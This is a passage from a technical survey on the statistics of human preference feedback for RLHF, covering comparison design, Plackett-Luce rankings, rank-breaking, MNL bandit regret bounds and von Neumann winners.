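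Measuring a large gap between two responses takes fewer comparisons if raters compare each with a response of intermediate quality. If A and C are 5 apart and M lies halfway between them, 713 comparisons of A with M and 713 of M with C give the same standard error as 3,760 direct comparisons of A with C. Using a much worse response as the intermediary can increase the number needed. If A and B are equally good and raters compare each only with a response that is worse by 5, then 7,520 comparisons, split evenly between A and B, estimate the gap between them with a standard error of 0.28. Only 50 direct comparisons would give the same standard error.

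Errors in large reward gaps matter less to the trained policy, though. Suppose two responses start out equally likely and β = 1. An error of 0.2 moves the probability of one response from 50% to 55% if the true gap is 0, but it moves the better response only from 99.3% to 99.5% if the true gap is 5.

Theorems on sample complexity, the number of choices that guarantees a given accuracy, usually ignore this. They have to hold even if every comparison is as lopsided as the assumptions allow. If no gap can exceed R, the lowest possible information per comparison is

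$$\gamma = \frac{1}{2 + e^{R} + e^{-R}},$$

and the bounds contain 1/γ or its square. This is the source of the factor exponential in the reward range that appears in much of the theory of RLHF. It describes the worst dataset, and a dataset of closely matched pairs can do far better.

### Which pairs to compare

*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) shows how accuracy depends on the comparison graph. It studies the minimax error, which is the smallest error that any estimation method can guarantee whatever the true utilities are. The N responses have utilities between −B and B, and the n comparisons are fixed in advance. The results cover both the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models.

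Their first theorem concerns only the pairs that raters compared. The squared error of the estimated gap, averaged over the comparisons made, is of order N/n for any comparison graph. Maximum likelihood achieves this rate, up to factors that depend on B. The bound B on utilities is needed because the minimax error grows without limit as B increases.

The graph matters for the gaps between responses that raters did not compare. Here the theorem uses the graph's Laplacian, which is the matrix Σ of the previous section with one feature per response. Its second-smallest eigenvalue λ₂ is zero if the graph falls into separate pieces and small if only a few comparisons hold it together. The total squared error over all N utilities is at most of order

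$$\frac{N}{\lambda_2\, n},$$

and no graph can bring it below order N²/n. Comparing all pairs equally often reaches that limit, and so does comparing every response with one common opponent. For other graphs the upper and lower bounds can be far apart, and *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) notes that they are not sharp in general.

The table shows the size of the effect, calculated for ten equally good responses. It gives the total number of comparisons needed to reduce the standard error of the least certain gap to 0.2.

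| Comparisons, spread evenly over | Total |
|---|---|
| all 45 pairs | 900 |
| nine pairs that share one common opponent | 1,800 |
| all pairs within two groups of five, plus one pair that joins the groups | 3,780 |
| a chain in which each response meets only the next | 8,100 |

Shah and colleagues also compare choices with numerical scores. The error shrinks at the same rate with both, and only the constant differs, even though a choice conveys at most one bit and a score can convey more. Whether to ask for scores or choices therefore depends on how noisy a single judgement of each kind is, not on the number of responses or judgements.

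### Winners and rankings

Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, studied whether showing raters more than two responses at once reduces the number of choices needed to find the best of N responses. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must return a response that would beat the best one with a probability above ½ − ε. The learner picks each choice set of size K after seeing the earlier results, and the raters are assumed to follow Luce's formula exactly.

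If raters name only the winner, the number of choices is of order

$$\frac{N}{\varepsilon^2} \ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

for every K from 2 to N. Larger sets do not improve the rate at all. If raters rank their top m responses, the lower bound falls by a factor of m, and Saha and Gopalan give algorithms that match it up to logarithmic factors. Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences*, found the same pattern for the harder task of ordering all N responses, with ln(N/δ) in place of ln(1/δ).

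Fisher information explains the difference. The hard cases for these tasks are near-ties, so this calculation assumes responses of equal utility. A response that wins with probability p contributes p(1 − p) to the total information in one choice. In a pair, each response contributes 0.25, for a total of 0.5. In a set of four, each wins a quarter of the time and contributes 3/16, for a total of 0.75. For K responses the total is 1 − 1/K, so choosing a winner from a set of any size gives less than twice the information of choosing from a pair.

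Under the Plackett-Luce model, a ranking is a series of such choices, and their information adds up. Ranking four responses means choosing from four, then three, then two, which gives 0.75 + 0.67 + 0.5, or about 1.92. Each further place in a ranking adds between 0.5 and 1, so sample complexity falls roughly in inverse proportion to m.

| What the rater reports | Information | Equivalent number of separate pairs | Information per response shown |
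|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Best of four | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.19 |
| Ranking of four | 1.92 | 3.8 | 0.48 |
| Best of nine | 0.89 | 1.8 | 0.10 |
| Ranking of nine | 6.17 | 12.3 | 0.69 |

If developers draw choice sets at random from a large pool of equal responses, the number of choices they need is inversely proportional to the first column of figures. If raters spend most of their time reading, the last column matters, and by that measure naming the best of four is worse than comparing pairs. But raters have to read the prompt too. If all their time goes on reading, sets of four like those of Ziegler and colleagues are more efficient than pairs once the prompt takes longer to read than two responses.

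A full ranking has an even larger advantage over naming only the winner when one response stands out. Suppose one response has a reward 5 higher than three others, which are equal. Naming the winner yields little information (0.04) because the result is nearly certain. A full ranking yields about 1.2, most of it from the order of the other three.

These figures depend on the assumption that a rater places the eighth response as carefully as the first. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* restricts its theory to small K for this reason. It cites advice to ask people about no more than seven options, but InstructGPT's raters ranked up to nine.

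### From estimation error to a policy

That paper extends the theory to the linear rewards of the previous section, θ·φ(x, y), with d features and raters who follow the Plackett-Luce model. In a language model, φ would be the output of the network without its last layer, held fixed while θ is fitted. The argument for pairs has four steps.

1. Estimate θ by maximum likelihood. At the true θ, the slope of the average log-likelihood is pure noise of size about √(d/n), and the curvature is at least γ in the directions that the data cover. The error is at most of the order of the noise divided by the curvature. With probability at least 1 − δ,

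$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|_{\Sigma + \lambda I} \le C \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n} + \lambda B^2}.$$

Here C is a constant and B bounds the length of θ. When λ is zero, the left side is the root-mean-square error of the predicted gaps over the pairs that raters compared.

2. Collect every θ that lies within this distance of the estimate. The true θ is very probably among them.

3. Score each policy by the lowest average utility, measured from the reference point v, that any θ in the collection gives it. Choose the policy with the highest score.

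4. Bound the loss. The chosen policy scores at least as high as the best policy, and its true utility is at least its score. So it can't lose more than the amount by which the scoring undervalues the best policy. That amount is at most twice the error from step 1 times the coverage factor described in the previous section.

The third step, pessimism, is what makes this the cautious policy of the previous section. In the constructed problem where the greedy policy fails, the four responses have the features and utilities below, and the true weights of the first two features are −1 and 0.1. (A third feature is zero for all of them.)

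| Response | Features | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1.0 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

Raters compare responses 1 and 2 many times, but compare 2 with 3 only once. Response 2 wins that comparison with probability 0.27. When it does, maximum likelihood makes the first weight as large as the bound on θ allows, and the greedy policy picks response 1 instead of response 4, losing 1.0 in utility. More comparisons of 1 with 2 don't help, because they carry no information about the first weight. The average loss stays near 0.27, above the 0.1 stated in the theorem.

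When the pessimistic score is measured from response 3, the penalty on response 1 after n comparisons is the estimation error multiplied by about √n, because only one comparison in n gives information about its first feature. The estimation error shrinks as 1/√n, so this penalty does not shrink as n grows. The multiplier for response 4 is about 1, so its penalty goes to zero. The loss of the pessimistic policy therefore falls as 1/√n. A matching lower bound shows that no method can achieve a loss of smaller order than √(d/n) across all problems with comparable coverage.

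The bound is a very loose estimate of error in practice. With 160,000 comparisons, as in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, and 4,096 features, a typical width for a language model of about 8 billion parameters, √(d/n) is 0.16. If gaps can be as large as 5, dividing by γ gives an error of 24 even with C = 1, which is several times larger than any possible gap. If nearly all the pairs are evenly matched, the usual large-sample approximation gives 0.32. The theorem is more useful for identifying poorly covered directions than for estimating the size of the error.

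Most reward models also train the features, which makes the reward nonlinear in the parameters. The paper extends the first step to smooth nonlinear rewards, but the bound then contains a term that does not go to zero as n grows. The paper leaves removing that term as an open problem.

### Fitting the whole ranking or its pairs

For rankings of K responses, the paper analyses both the full Plackett-Luce likelihood and rank-breaking. Both estimators converge, and both give good policies when combined with pessimism. But the bound for the full likelihood has a factor of K⁴ inside the square root that the bound for rank-breaking lacks. Taken literally, the full-likelihood bound implies that going from rankings of four to rankings of nine would require about 26 times as many rankings for the same guarantee.

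Longer rankings can't really be less informative, because under the Plackett-Luce model a developer could keep four responses at random from each ranking of nine and have valid rankings of four. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* says that its bound's dependence on K, the number of responses ranked at once, is probably loose. Later work on online learning obtains bounds that improve with longer rankings, including a result by Lee, Yi and Oh that Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) describe in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*.

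With enough data, the full likelihood is more accurate than split pairs, because maximum likelihood has the smallest possible large-sample variance when the model is right. If the responses have equal utility, split pairs from rankings of four retain 1.80 of the 1.92 units of information, or 94%. The share is 87.5% for rankings of nine and never falls below 75% for rankings of any length.

The larger danger is overconfidence in the estimates, because standard software treats the pairs from a ranking as independent. If they were, the six pairs in a ranking of four would carry 3 units of information. For rankings of K responses, the software therefore understates the variance of each estimated gap by a factor of (K + 1)/3. The reported standard errors are 23% too small for rankings of four and 45% too small for rankings of nine. Resampling whole rankings instead of pairs avoids the problem.

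The paper's experiments agree with the theory, but they use simulated rankings. With three random features and 10 to 500 rankings, the full likelihood had the smaller error, and its advantage was larger for K = 9 than for K = 4.

Katkuri and colleagues also tested both losses on rankings produced by a vision-language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rather than by a formula. The model ranked three, four or five images of a simulated robot arm by how far its task had progressed. The researchers then trained a reward model on the rankings and a control policy on the reward. Across three tasks and three ranking lengths, the full likelihood led to a higher success rate in three of the nine comparisons and rank-breaking in six. The largest difference, 26% against 7% for pressing a button with rankings of five, had a p-value of 0.045 before correction for multiple tests and 0.405 after. With five training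 runs per condition, the experiment was unlikely to detect a loss of information that should be only 4% to 8% at these lengths.

Longer rankings brought no clear benefit there either. With the same number of queries, a reward model trained on single pairs reached success rates of 89%, 39% and 38% on the three tasks, compared with 86%, 48% and 41% for one trained on full rankings of four. The model's rankings may not follow the Plackett-Luce model, and final success depends on many things besides the reward, so the experiment is weak evidence against the calculations above. It does suggest that the choice between the two losses matters little for short rankings.

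### When splitting a ranking is safe

Fang and colleagues describe rank-breaking as fitting a misspecified Bradley-Terry model to dependent pairs, and trace the method to work by Azari Soufiani and co-authors in 2013. Despite the misspecification, the estimator can still be consistent, meaning that it approaches the true value as the data grow. Under the Plackett-Luce model, the order of each pair in a full ranking has the probability that Bradley-Terry gives it, so the true utilities minimise the expected loss. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* shows that this also holds for nonlinear rewards.

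The same reasoning applies to winner feedback, and Saha and Gopalan's algorithms rely on it. IIA implies that, among the rounds won by A or B, A's average share of wins is v(A)/(v(A) + v(B)), whichever other responses were present. This step fails when some responses are near-duplicates.

Whether the estimates are consistent depends on which pairs the developer keeps. When a rater working down a ranking first picks one of A and B, the chance of picking A is v(A)/(v(A) + v(B)), regardless of what else remains. The developer can therefore keep or weight the pair according to how early that pick came, but selecting pairs by where the loser later ranked causes bias.

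In the earlier example with weights 6, 3 and 1, the developer might keep only the adjacent pairs from each ranking, so that A, B, C becomes A over B and B over C. Or raters might name only the worst response, and the developer might record that each of the other two beat it.

| Odds | True value | Neighbouring pairs only | Worst response only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 2 | 1.78 | 2.84 |
| B against C | 3 | 2.69 | 3.26 |
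| A against C | 6 | 3.72 | 9.28 |

Unlimited data would not correct either column. When raters report only the worst response, the model should be fitted using the probability of that report, which Fang and colleagues call the marginal likelihood. It is the sum of the Plackett-Luce probabilities of all rankings that end with that response.

Even where weighting all pairs equally gives consistent estimates, unequal weights can give more accurate ones. A choice from k remaining responses produces k − 1 pairs that all depend on one decision, so counting each pair in full gives early choices too much influence. For responses of equal utility, weighting each of these pairs by 2/k makes rank-breaking as accurate as the full likelihood in large samples. Khetan and Oh (2016) studied how to weight pairs from partial rankings in general so that the estimates are consistent and efficient.

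The weight given to each pair also matters when rankings differ in length. InstructGPT's loss averages over the pairs in each ranking, so a pair from a ranking of four responses counts six times as much as a pair from a ranking of nine. If all responses have equal utility, estimates are most accurate when it counts twice as much. With equal numbers of rankings of four and nine, InstructGPT's averaging would retain 75% of the information available under the best weighting, while weighting every pair equally would retain 94%. This calculation leaves out the overfitting that Ouyang and colleagues encountered.

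### Choosing the sets before asking anyone

With features, a developer can work out before collecting any choices which sets would teach the most. Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Few to Rank Many*, do this with a D-optimal design, a standard tool for planning experiments. Let A_S be the matrix whose columns are the feature differences between all pairs in a choice set S. The design is the probability distribution π over choice sets that maximises

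$$\log \det \Big( \sum_S \pi(S)\, A_S A_S^{\top} \Big).$$

A larger determinant means a smaller volume of plausible values for θ. By a classical equivalence theorem, the design that maximises the determinant also minimises the uncertainty of the least certain prediction.

Finding the best design is computationally hard because there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten responses from a hundred. The algorithm of Thekumparampil and colleagues starts from some distribution over these sets and repeatedly shifts probability toward the set that would raise the objective fastest. It searches only a random sample of the sets at each step, and they prove that it still converges to the best design.

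Thekumparampil and colleagues tested their design without human raters. In one experiment, they simulated rankings from the Plackett-Luce model with randomly drawn weights, for answers from three question-answering datasets. In the other, they used the rankings of 100 answers already stored in two of those datasets and treated them as free of noise. In both experiments, their design ordered the answers more accurately than random choice sets did, and larger sets improved accuracy for a given number of rankings. The tests therefore show that the design works if the feedback follows the model or contains no errors, but they don't show whether people answer consistently about the sets it selects.

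The design also favours responses with very different features, regardless of how lopsided the resulting choices will be. For a single weight, a wider difference adds information only until the utility gap reaches about 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time. Beyond that, the choice is so predictable that it provides less information. Thekumparampil and colleagues assume that no gap exceeds 2, so their theory doesn't cover this range. A developer whose responses vary more in quality could use a rough first estimate of the rewards to calculate each pair's choice probability, p, and multiply the pair's contribution by p(1 − p).

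## What do regret bounds promise when the learner picks the responses to be compared?

The designs of Thekumparampil and colleagues fix the choice sets before anyone answers. An online learner picks each set after seeing the earlier choices, so it can stop asking about responses that have already lost badly. Most of the theory of such learners comes from retail research on a problem called the MNL bandit. In a bandit problem, a learner acts repeatedly and sees only the results of the actions it took.

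### A shop that learns while it sells

In the version that Agrawal, Avadhanula and colleagues (2017) analysed in *MNL-Bandit*, a shop has N products and T customers, who arrive one at a time. The shop shows each customer a set of products, usually no more than K, and the customer buys one of them or nothing. Customers follow Luce's formula, with a weight v_i for each product and a weight of 1 for buying nothing. If product i earns r_i and the products in a set S have a total weight of V, the set earns on average

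$$R(S) = \sum_{i \in S} \frac{v_i}{1 + V}\, r_i.$$

The regret is the revenue that the shop loses, over all T customers, by not always showing the best set.

That set may leave out the most popular products. Suppose A has weight 0.6 and earns $2 per sale, while B has weight 0.3 and earns $10. Showing B alone earns $2.31 per customer. Adding A lowers this to $2.21, because some customers who would have bought B now buy A.

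Earlier methods explored a fixed collection of sets, then committed to the one that looked best. Deciding when to stop exploring required knowing in advance how far the best set was ahead of the second best. Agrawal and colleagues avoid this requirement with an algorithm that works in epochs. During an epoch, the shop shows the same set to one customer after another until somebody buys nothing. Customers then buy product i an average of v_i times per epoch. Among customers who buy either i or nothing, each buys i with probability v_i/(1 + v_i) and nothing with probability 1/(1 + v_i), so the average number of purchases of i before the first "nothing" is the ratio of the two, v_i. Product A therefore sells 0.6 times per epoch on average, whether or not the set also includes B.

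The algorithm averages these counts over every epoch that included product i and adds a margin for uncertainty. It then shows the set that would earn the most if these optimistic weights were true. An overrated product gets into the set and sells less than expected, and its margin shrinks. If no product earns more than 1 and none is more popular than buying nothing, the regret is at most of order √(NT log NT). The paper later relaxes the condition on popularity. The margins are wide, and with 100 products, after 1,000 epochs, a product's margin is still above 1, the largest weight allowed, unless the product has appeared in more than about 440 of those epochs.

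### The best possible rates

Chen and Wang (2017) proved in *A Note on a Tight Lower Bound for Capacitated MNL-Bandit Assortment Selection* that no algorithm can achieve regret of lower order than √(NT) when K is at most N/4, so the upper and lower bounds match up to logarithms. In their hard case, every product earns 1 and has weight 1/K, except for K products whose weight is higher by a factor of 1 + ε. With ε near 0.05√(N/T), T customers are too few to show reliably which products are better. With 100 products and constants ignored, the shop loses about 10% of the maximum revenue per customer over 10,000 customers, and about 1% over a million.

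A shop with many products can describe each product i by a vector x_i of d features and assume that its weight is exp(θ·x_i). The regret then depends on d and on some seemingly minor details.

| Setting | Best regret known, up to logarithms |
|---|---|
| N products, no features | √(NT) |
| d features, all products earn the same, "nothing" has weight 1 | d√(T/K) |
| d features, products earn different amounts | d√T |
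| d features, moderate number of products N | √(dT log N) |

The second and third rows come from Lee and Oh (2024), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Multinomial Logistic Bandit*, who also proved matching lower bounds for both. When all products earn the same and buying nothing has weight v₀, the rate is

$$\frac{\sqrt{v_0 K}}{v_0 + K}\, d\sqrt{T}.$$

If v₀, the weight of buying nothing, is 1, larger sets reduce regret, but if v₀ grows in proportion to the set size K, they don't. Earlier bounds seemed to conflict on the effect of K partly because the papers made different assumptions about v₀. Lee and Oh attribute the benefit of larger sets to the extra information they provide. But there is also less to lose with a larger set, because sales are less sensitive to the products' weights. Suppose v₀ is 1. If a shop shows one product of weight 1, half the customers buy, and raising that weight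 by 10% increases sales by 2.4 percentage points. If it shows nine such products, 90% of customers buy, and raising all nine weights by 10% adds only 0.8 points.

The last row of the table does not contradict the lower bound of d√T, because Lee and Oh's hard case for equal revenues has about K·2^d products, which makes log N of order d. With 100 candidates and 4,096 features, √(d log N) is about 30 times smaller than d. Earlier bounds with √d also had a factor that grows exponentially with the length of θ. *Improved Confidence Regions and Optimal Algorithms for Online and Offline Linear MNL* (Han, Blanchet and Zhou, 2025) removed that factor, and *Optimal Online and Offline Algorithms for Contextual MNL* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) extended the result to shops that also set prices.

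*Enjoying Non-linearity in Multinomial Logistic Bandits* (2025) uses nearly the same name as Lee and Oh for a different problem, in which the learner takes a single action and one of several outcomes follows. Its bounds don't carry over to problems where the learner chooses a set.

### How rating differs from selling

A rater who must pick a response has no option to buy nothing, so the epochs of Agrawal and colleagues would never end, and the choices would reveal weights only relative to each other. Regret in the seller's sense also becomes meaningless. If every response earns the same and the rater always picks one, every set earns the full amount, and Lee and Oh's formula accordingly goes to zero as v₀ does. A developer could restore a fixed point of comparison by adding a "none of these is acceptable" button or by putting the same reference response in every set. With a reference response,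 A wins on average v(A)/v(reference) times before the reference next wins.

The developer also wants the best response and not the most profitable set. Saha and Gopalan (2019), in *Combinatorial Bandits with Relative Feedback*, study a regret closer to this aim. In each round the learner loses the difference between the best response's weight and the average weight of the responses it shows, so only showing the best response alone costs nothing. If raters rank their top m responses, the lowest achievable regret is of order

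$$\frac{N}{m} \ln T.$$

As in their earlier work, larger sets help only if they bring longer rankings. A bound that grows with ln T grows much more slowly than one that grows with √T, but the √T bounds hold for all problems at once, while the ln T bound holds for one fixed problem. Its constant also grows without limit as the gap between the best and second-best responses shrinks to zero.

Their algorithm records how often each response has beaten each of the others and sets an upper limit on the true probability that it wins. It builds sets of m + 1 responses from those that could still be the best, each time adding a strong opponent to the ones already chosen. Once the evidence for one winner is strong enough, it mostly shows that response alone. This suits the beverage company in their example, which has to sell something while it learns. In a rating project, it would mean that the work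 is finished, since a rater who sees one response has nothing to choose between.

A shop wants the customer's purchase itself, but a developer uses a rater's choice only as evidence of what users will want. Paid raters lose little by reading a poor response, so the developer can explore freely and judge the result by the final policy's suboptimality gap. Regret matters again when users of a live product make the choices, because they have to read the bad answers. In either case the bounds concern the utilities of whoever made the choices, so a learner could have almost no regret by its raters' standards and still produce answers that users dislike.

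Finally, the proofs require utilities that stay fixed. Lee and Oh allow the features to change arbitrarily between rounds, even adversarially, but the weights θ on those features must stay the same. *Combinatorial Reinforcement Learning with Preference Feedback* (Lee and Oh, 2025) allows a user's state to change with what they have seen, as on a news site, but the rule linking state to choice stays fixed. Rating projects revise their guidelines and replace their raters, which can change how responses are chosen. An online learner has difficulty detecting such changes because it rarely shows the responses it has ruled out.

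### What the proofs take from IIA

The number of purchases of product i in an epoch has mean v_i only because the odds of buying i rather than nothing are the same in every set. Agrawal and colleagues link this step to IIA. If the odds depended on the other products in the set, the average over epochs would mix the odds from different sets, in proportions that depend on the algorithm's earlier choices. More data would then narrow the margin of error around an average that doesn't describe the odds in any particular set.

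The second use is prediction. *Assortment Optimization under Unknown MultiNomial Logit Choice Models* (2017) shows that a seller can learn the choice probabilities for every set without testing every set. A shop with 100 products can form 3.9 million sets of four, but under Luce's model 100 weights determine the choice probabilities for all of them. A learner that assumed no relation between the sets would have to treat each as a separate option. The standard bandit rate for M options and T customers is √(MT), which is uninformative until T exceeds M. That takes 3.9 million customers here, compared with about 100 under IIA.

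Saha and Gopalan's algorithm needs IIA for rank-breaking (see the previous section). Adapting any of these algorithms to raters who violate IIA would require a different model of choice and probably far more questions.

### Choosing what to ask: M-AUPO

In *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, Lee, Yi and Oh (2025) adapt the bandit methods to rating. In each round a prompt arrives at random, and the learner picks at least two and at most K of the prompt's N candidate responses. A rater then ranks them, and the rankings are assumed to follow the Plackett-Luce model. Rewards are linear, θ·φ(x, y), with feature vectors of length at most 1 and θ of length at most B. After T rounds the learner outputs the policy that picks the response with the highest estimated reward. Only that policy's suboptimality gap is measured, so the quality of the responses shown to raters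 during learning doesn't count.

Their algorithm, M-AUPO, picks the set about which it has most to learn. In the version that uses rank-breaking, the score of a set S is

$$f(S) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{\{a,b\} \subset S} p_{ab}(1 - p_{ab})\, \big\| \phi(x,a) - \phi(x,b) \big\|^2_{H^{-1}}.$$

Here p_ab is the current estimate of the chance that a beats b, and H adds up the information from all earlier comparisons. The squared distance is large when a and b differ in a direction about which those comparisons gave little information. The factor p(1 − p), which the design of Thekumparampil and colleagues lacks, steers M-AUPO away from pairs whose outcome is nearly certain.

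The algorithm starts with the best pair and repeatedly adds whichever response raises the score most. It stops at K responses, or earlier if every addition would lower the score. If the candidates are about equally good, it never stops early, because f(S) is then proportional to the sum of squared distances from the centre of the set, and adding a point can't reduce that sum.

The rule can oddly favor adding a near-copy of a response over adding a more distinct one. If the first pair contributes 1 to the sum, the score is 0.5. Adding a response halfway between the two leaves the score at 0.5, but adding a near-copy of either one raises it to 0.67. This makes sense under the Plackett-Luce model, because the copy is compared separately with the other response and so gives more evidence about the same difference. But a person who has just ranked one version above the other response is unlikely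 to judge the second version independently.

After each ranking, the learner updates θ once for every pair in it, by a method called online mirror descent. For a winner w and a loser l, the step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,(1 - p_{wl})\, \tilde{H}^{-1} \big( \phi(x,w) - \phi(x,l) \big),$$

where η is a step size and H̃ is H plus η times the information from the current ranking's pairs so far. If the result is longer than B, the learner moves it back to the nearest allowed value. A surprising result moves the estimate further. If the learner gave a response a 90% chance and it loses, the factor 1 − p is nine times as large as when it wins. The cost of an update stays the same throughout, while refitting by maximum likelihood takes longer as the data grow. To show that these cheap estimates are accurate enough, Lee and colleagues rely on a confidence bound from Lee and Oh (2025),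 in *Improved Online Confidence Bounds for Multinomial Logistic Bandits*.

### The bound and its second term

With rank-breaking and sets of size |S_t| in round t, the suboptimality gap is at most of order

$$\frac{d}{T} \sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{1}{|S_t|}} + \frac{d^2}{\kappa T}, \qquad \kappa = e^{-6B},$$

up to logarithms. If every set has K responses, the first term is d/√(KT), so rankings of eight would halve it compared with pairs. Earlier bounds for ranking feedback stayed the same or got worse as K grew. Lee and colleagues also prove that no method can bring the gap below the order d/(K√T). They call this nearly matching, and the remaining difference is a factor of √K. The upper bound probably has the right order, because the information in a ranking grows roughly in proportion to K, and errors shrink with the square root of the information.

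Lee and colleagues stress that the first term has no factor exponential in B, and conclude that the exponential factor in earlier work came from loose analysis. Their proof divides the rounds into two groups. In most rounds the learner already knows every reward gap to within 1, and there the information per comparison can't be too small. The remaining "warm-up" rounds, where it knows less, are limited in number, but the limit contains 1/κ, so the exponential factor has moved to the second term.

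That term shrinks faster, as 1/T instead of 1/√T, and eventually it becomes negligible. With constants and logarithms ignored, the two terms are equal when

$$T = d^2 K e^{12B}.$$

For B = 1, d = 5 and K = 5, the second term is larger than the first until about 20 million rounds. After 200 rounds, the length of the paper's synthetic experiment, the first term is 0.16 and the second is 50, although no two rewards in that problem can differ by more than 2. With B = 2, the crossover comes after about 3 trillion rounds. In the version that uses the full Plackett-Luce likelihood, the second term has an extra factor of K⁴, which is 625 when K is 5.

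So the theorem proves that larger sets help in the long run, but it doesn't guarantee that they help in rating projects of realistic size. Evidence about projects of that size has to come from experiments.

### Who did the ranking

In the synthetic experiment, Lee and colleagues drew θ at random and simulated raters from the Plackett-Luce model, for 100 prompts with 100 responses each. The gap fell as K rose from 2 to 10. With K = 5 and rank-breaking, M-AUPO had a gap of 0.02 after 200 rounds, compared with 0.07 for sets of five drawn at random. A method that compared its current top-rated response with a random one had a gap of 0.13. Ranking random responses thus did better than comparing pairs, and selecting the responses to rank reduced the gap much further.

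The other experiment used 5,000 prompts from each of two public datasets. TREC-DL has 100 answers per prompt, and Nectar has seven. The features were the 2,048 numbers in the last hidden layer of Gemma 2B, a small language model. After 20,000 rounds with K = 3, M-AUPO again had the smallest gap. On a rescaled measure, its gap was 0.22 on TREC-DL, compared with 0.29 for random sets, and 0.17 on Nectar, compared with 0.21. Larger K helped here too.

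The text in TREC-DL and Nectar is real, but no person ranked the responses in either experiment. Lee and colleagues generated the rankings from the scores of a reward model built on Mistral-7B, which they treated as the "true" utilities. This does test the assumption that utilities are linear in Gemma's features, since the Mistral-based model's scores need not be. But that model gives each response a single score, regardless of which other responses are offered with it, so the simulated raters satisfy both IIA and the shared-utility assumption by construction.

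### Turning comparisons into rewards

Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms require a numerical reward after each attempt. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) shows that such an algorithm can be used unchanged with an interface between it and the raters. The interface keeps one fixed reference response and a list of all reward functions still consistent with the data. When the algorithm queries the reward of a new response, the interface does the following.

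1. It checks whether the reward functions on the list nearly agree about how much better the new response is than the reference. If they do, it returns that difference and asks nobody.

2. Otherwise it asks for m comparisons of the new response with the reference, and uses the link function to convert the share of wins into a difference in reward.

3. It removes from the list every reward function that fits the collected differences badly.

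The algorithm needs no more attempts than it would with true rewards, as long as it tolerates small errors in them. The number of comparisons is of order

$$\frac{d^2}{\alpha^2 g^2},$$

where d now measures the complexity of the class of reward functions, g is the error that the algorithm tolerates, and α is the smallest slope of the link function over the possible range of rewards. However many attempts the algorithm makes, this number doesn't grow. For the logistic link, α is the lowest information per comparison, γ, from the previous section, so the exponential factor is back. If rewards can differ by 5, 1/α² is about 22,600. Wang and colleagues conjectured that a measure of the slope near the actual rewards could replace α. They also give a specialised algorithm whose number of comparisons grows more slowly with d.

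Step 2 needs m independent answers to the same question. One rater asked twice will mostly repeat the first answer, so the developer has to ask different people. The result is then a utility only if those people all have the same utility.

The conversion also requires the right link function, even when every pair has been compared an unlimited number of times and the order of the responses is known. Wang and colleagues construct a case with three outcomes in which the first beats the second 70% of the time, the second beats the third 80% of the time, and the first beats the third 90.3% of the time. The logistic link fits these figures with utilities of 0.847, 0 and −1.386, and another increasing link fits them with 0.2, 0 and −0.3. One action leads to the first outcome with probability 0.61 and otherwise to the third, while another always leads to the second. (The paper swaps 0.61 and 0.39,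 which would make the second action better under both links.) The first action has an expected utility of −0.024 under the logistic link and +0.005 under the other, while the second action's is 0 under both, so the better action depends on the link. If raters never made errors, the problem would be worse, because their choices would reveal only the order of the outcomes.

For rankings of K responses, the interface can show K/2 copies of the new response and K/2 copies of the reference. Under the Plackett-Luce model, one ranking then contains K/2 independent comparisons, which reduces the number of queries by a factor roughly proportional to K. Wang and colleagues suspect that the saving in their result is an artifact of the model, since a person is unlikely to rank several copies of the same two items independently. The same independence assumption leads M-AUPO to favor near-copies.

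### When no utilities fit

The second half of *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* drops utilities and assumes only that, for any two responses, a rater prefers the first with a fixed probability. These preferences may form a cycle, so there may be no best response. Wang and colleagues instead look for a von Neumann winner, which always exists. This is a policy, possibly randomised, that wins on average at least half the time against any other policy.

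Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time. If raters compare all pairs equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks A first, because A wins 65% of its comparisons overall. But a policy that always answers A would lose to one that always answers C. The von Neumann winner answers A with probability 1/6, B with probability 1/6 and C with probability 2/3, and it wins half its comparisons against each of the three.

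To find such a policy, Wang and colleagues let two copies of a learning algorithm play against each other. Each produces a response, a rater picks one, and the winner receives a reward of 1 and the loser 0. Each copy's opponent keeps changing, so the algorithm must have low regret even when an adversary chooses the rewards. If it does, the average of the policies it has played approaches a von Neumann winner. This works when raters judge only the end result. If they judge the whole process, such as every step a robot takes, Wang and colleagues use a more elaborate algorithm that fits a model of the environment and the preferences.

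The method needs neither a link function nor the product rule, and IIA is irrelevant because the method uses only pairs. However, it can't pool evidence through a utility. With 100 responses to a single prompt and the standard √(NT) regret, the theorem requires about 160,000 comparisons, before logarithmic factors, to come within 0.1 of a von Neumann winner. A developer with many prompts would have to assume some structure that links them, for instance that the preference probabilities are a smooth function of features. The probabilities must also stay fixed over time. They are averages over the raters, so the winner can be a policy that a large minority of raters would always vote against.

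## What goes wrong when a choice set contains near-duplicate responses?

In 1960, the year after Luce published his model, the economist Gérard Debreu raised an objection that became known as the red bus and blue bus problem. Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a blue bus. The bus company then adds a red bus that differs only in colour. As Blavatskyy (2023) describes the example, the car should keep its half, because drivers have no new reason to switch, and the two buses should split the other half. But in Luce's model, the car and the blue bus have equal weights, and the red bus must have the same weight as the blue one. Each option therefore gets a third of the commuters, so the car's share falls from a half to a third.

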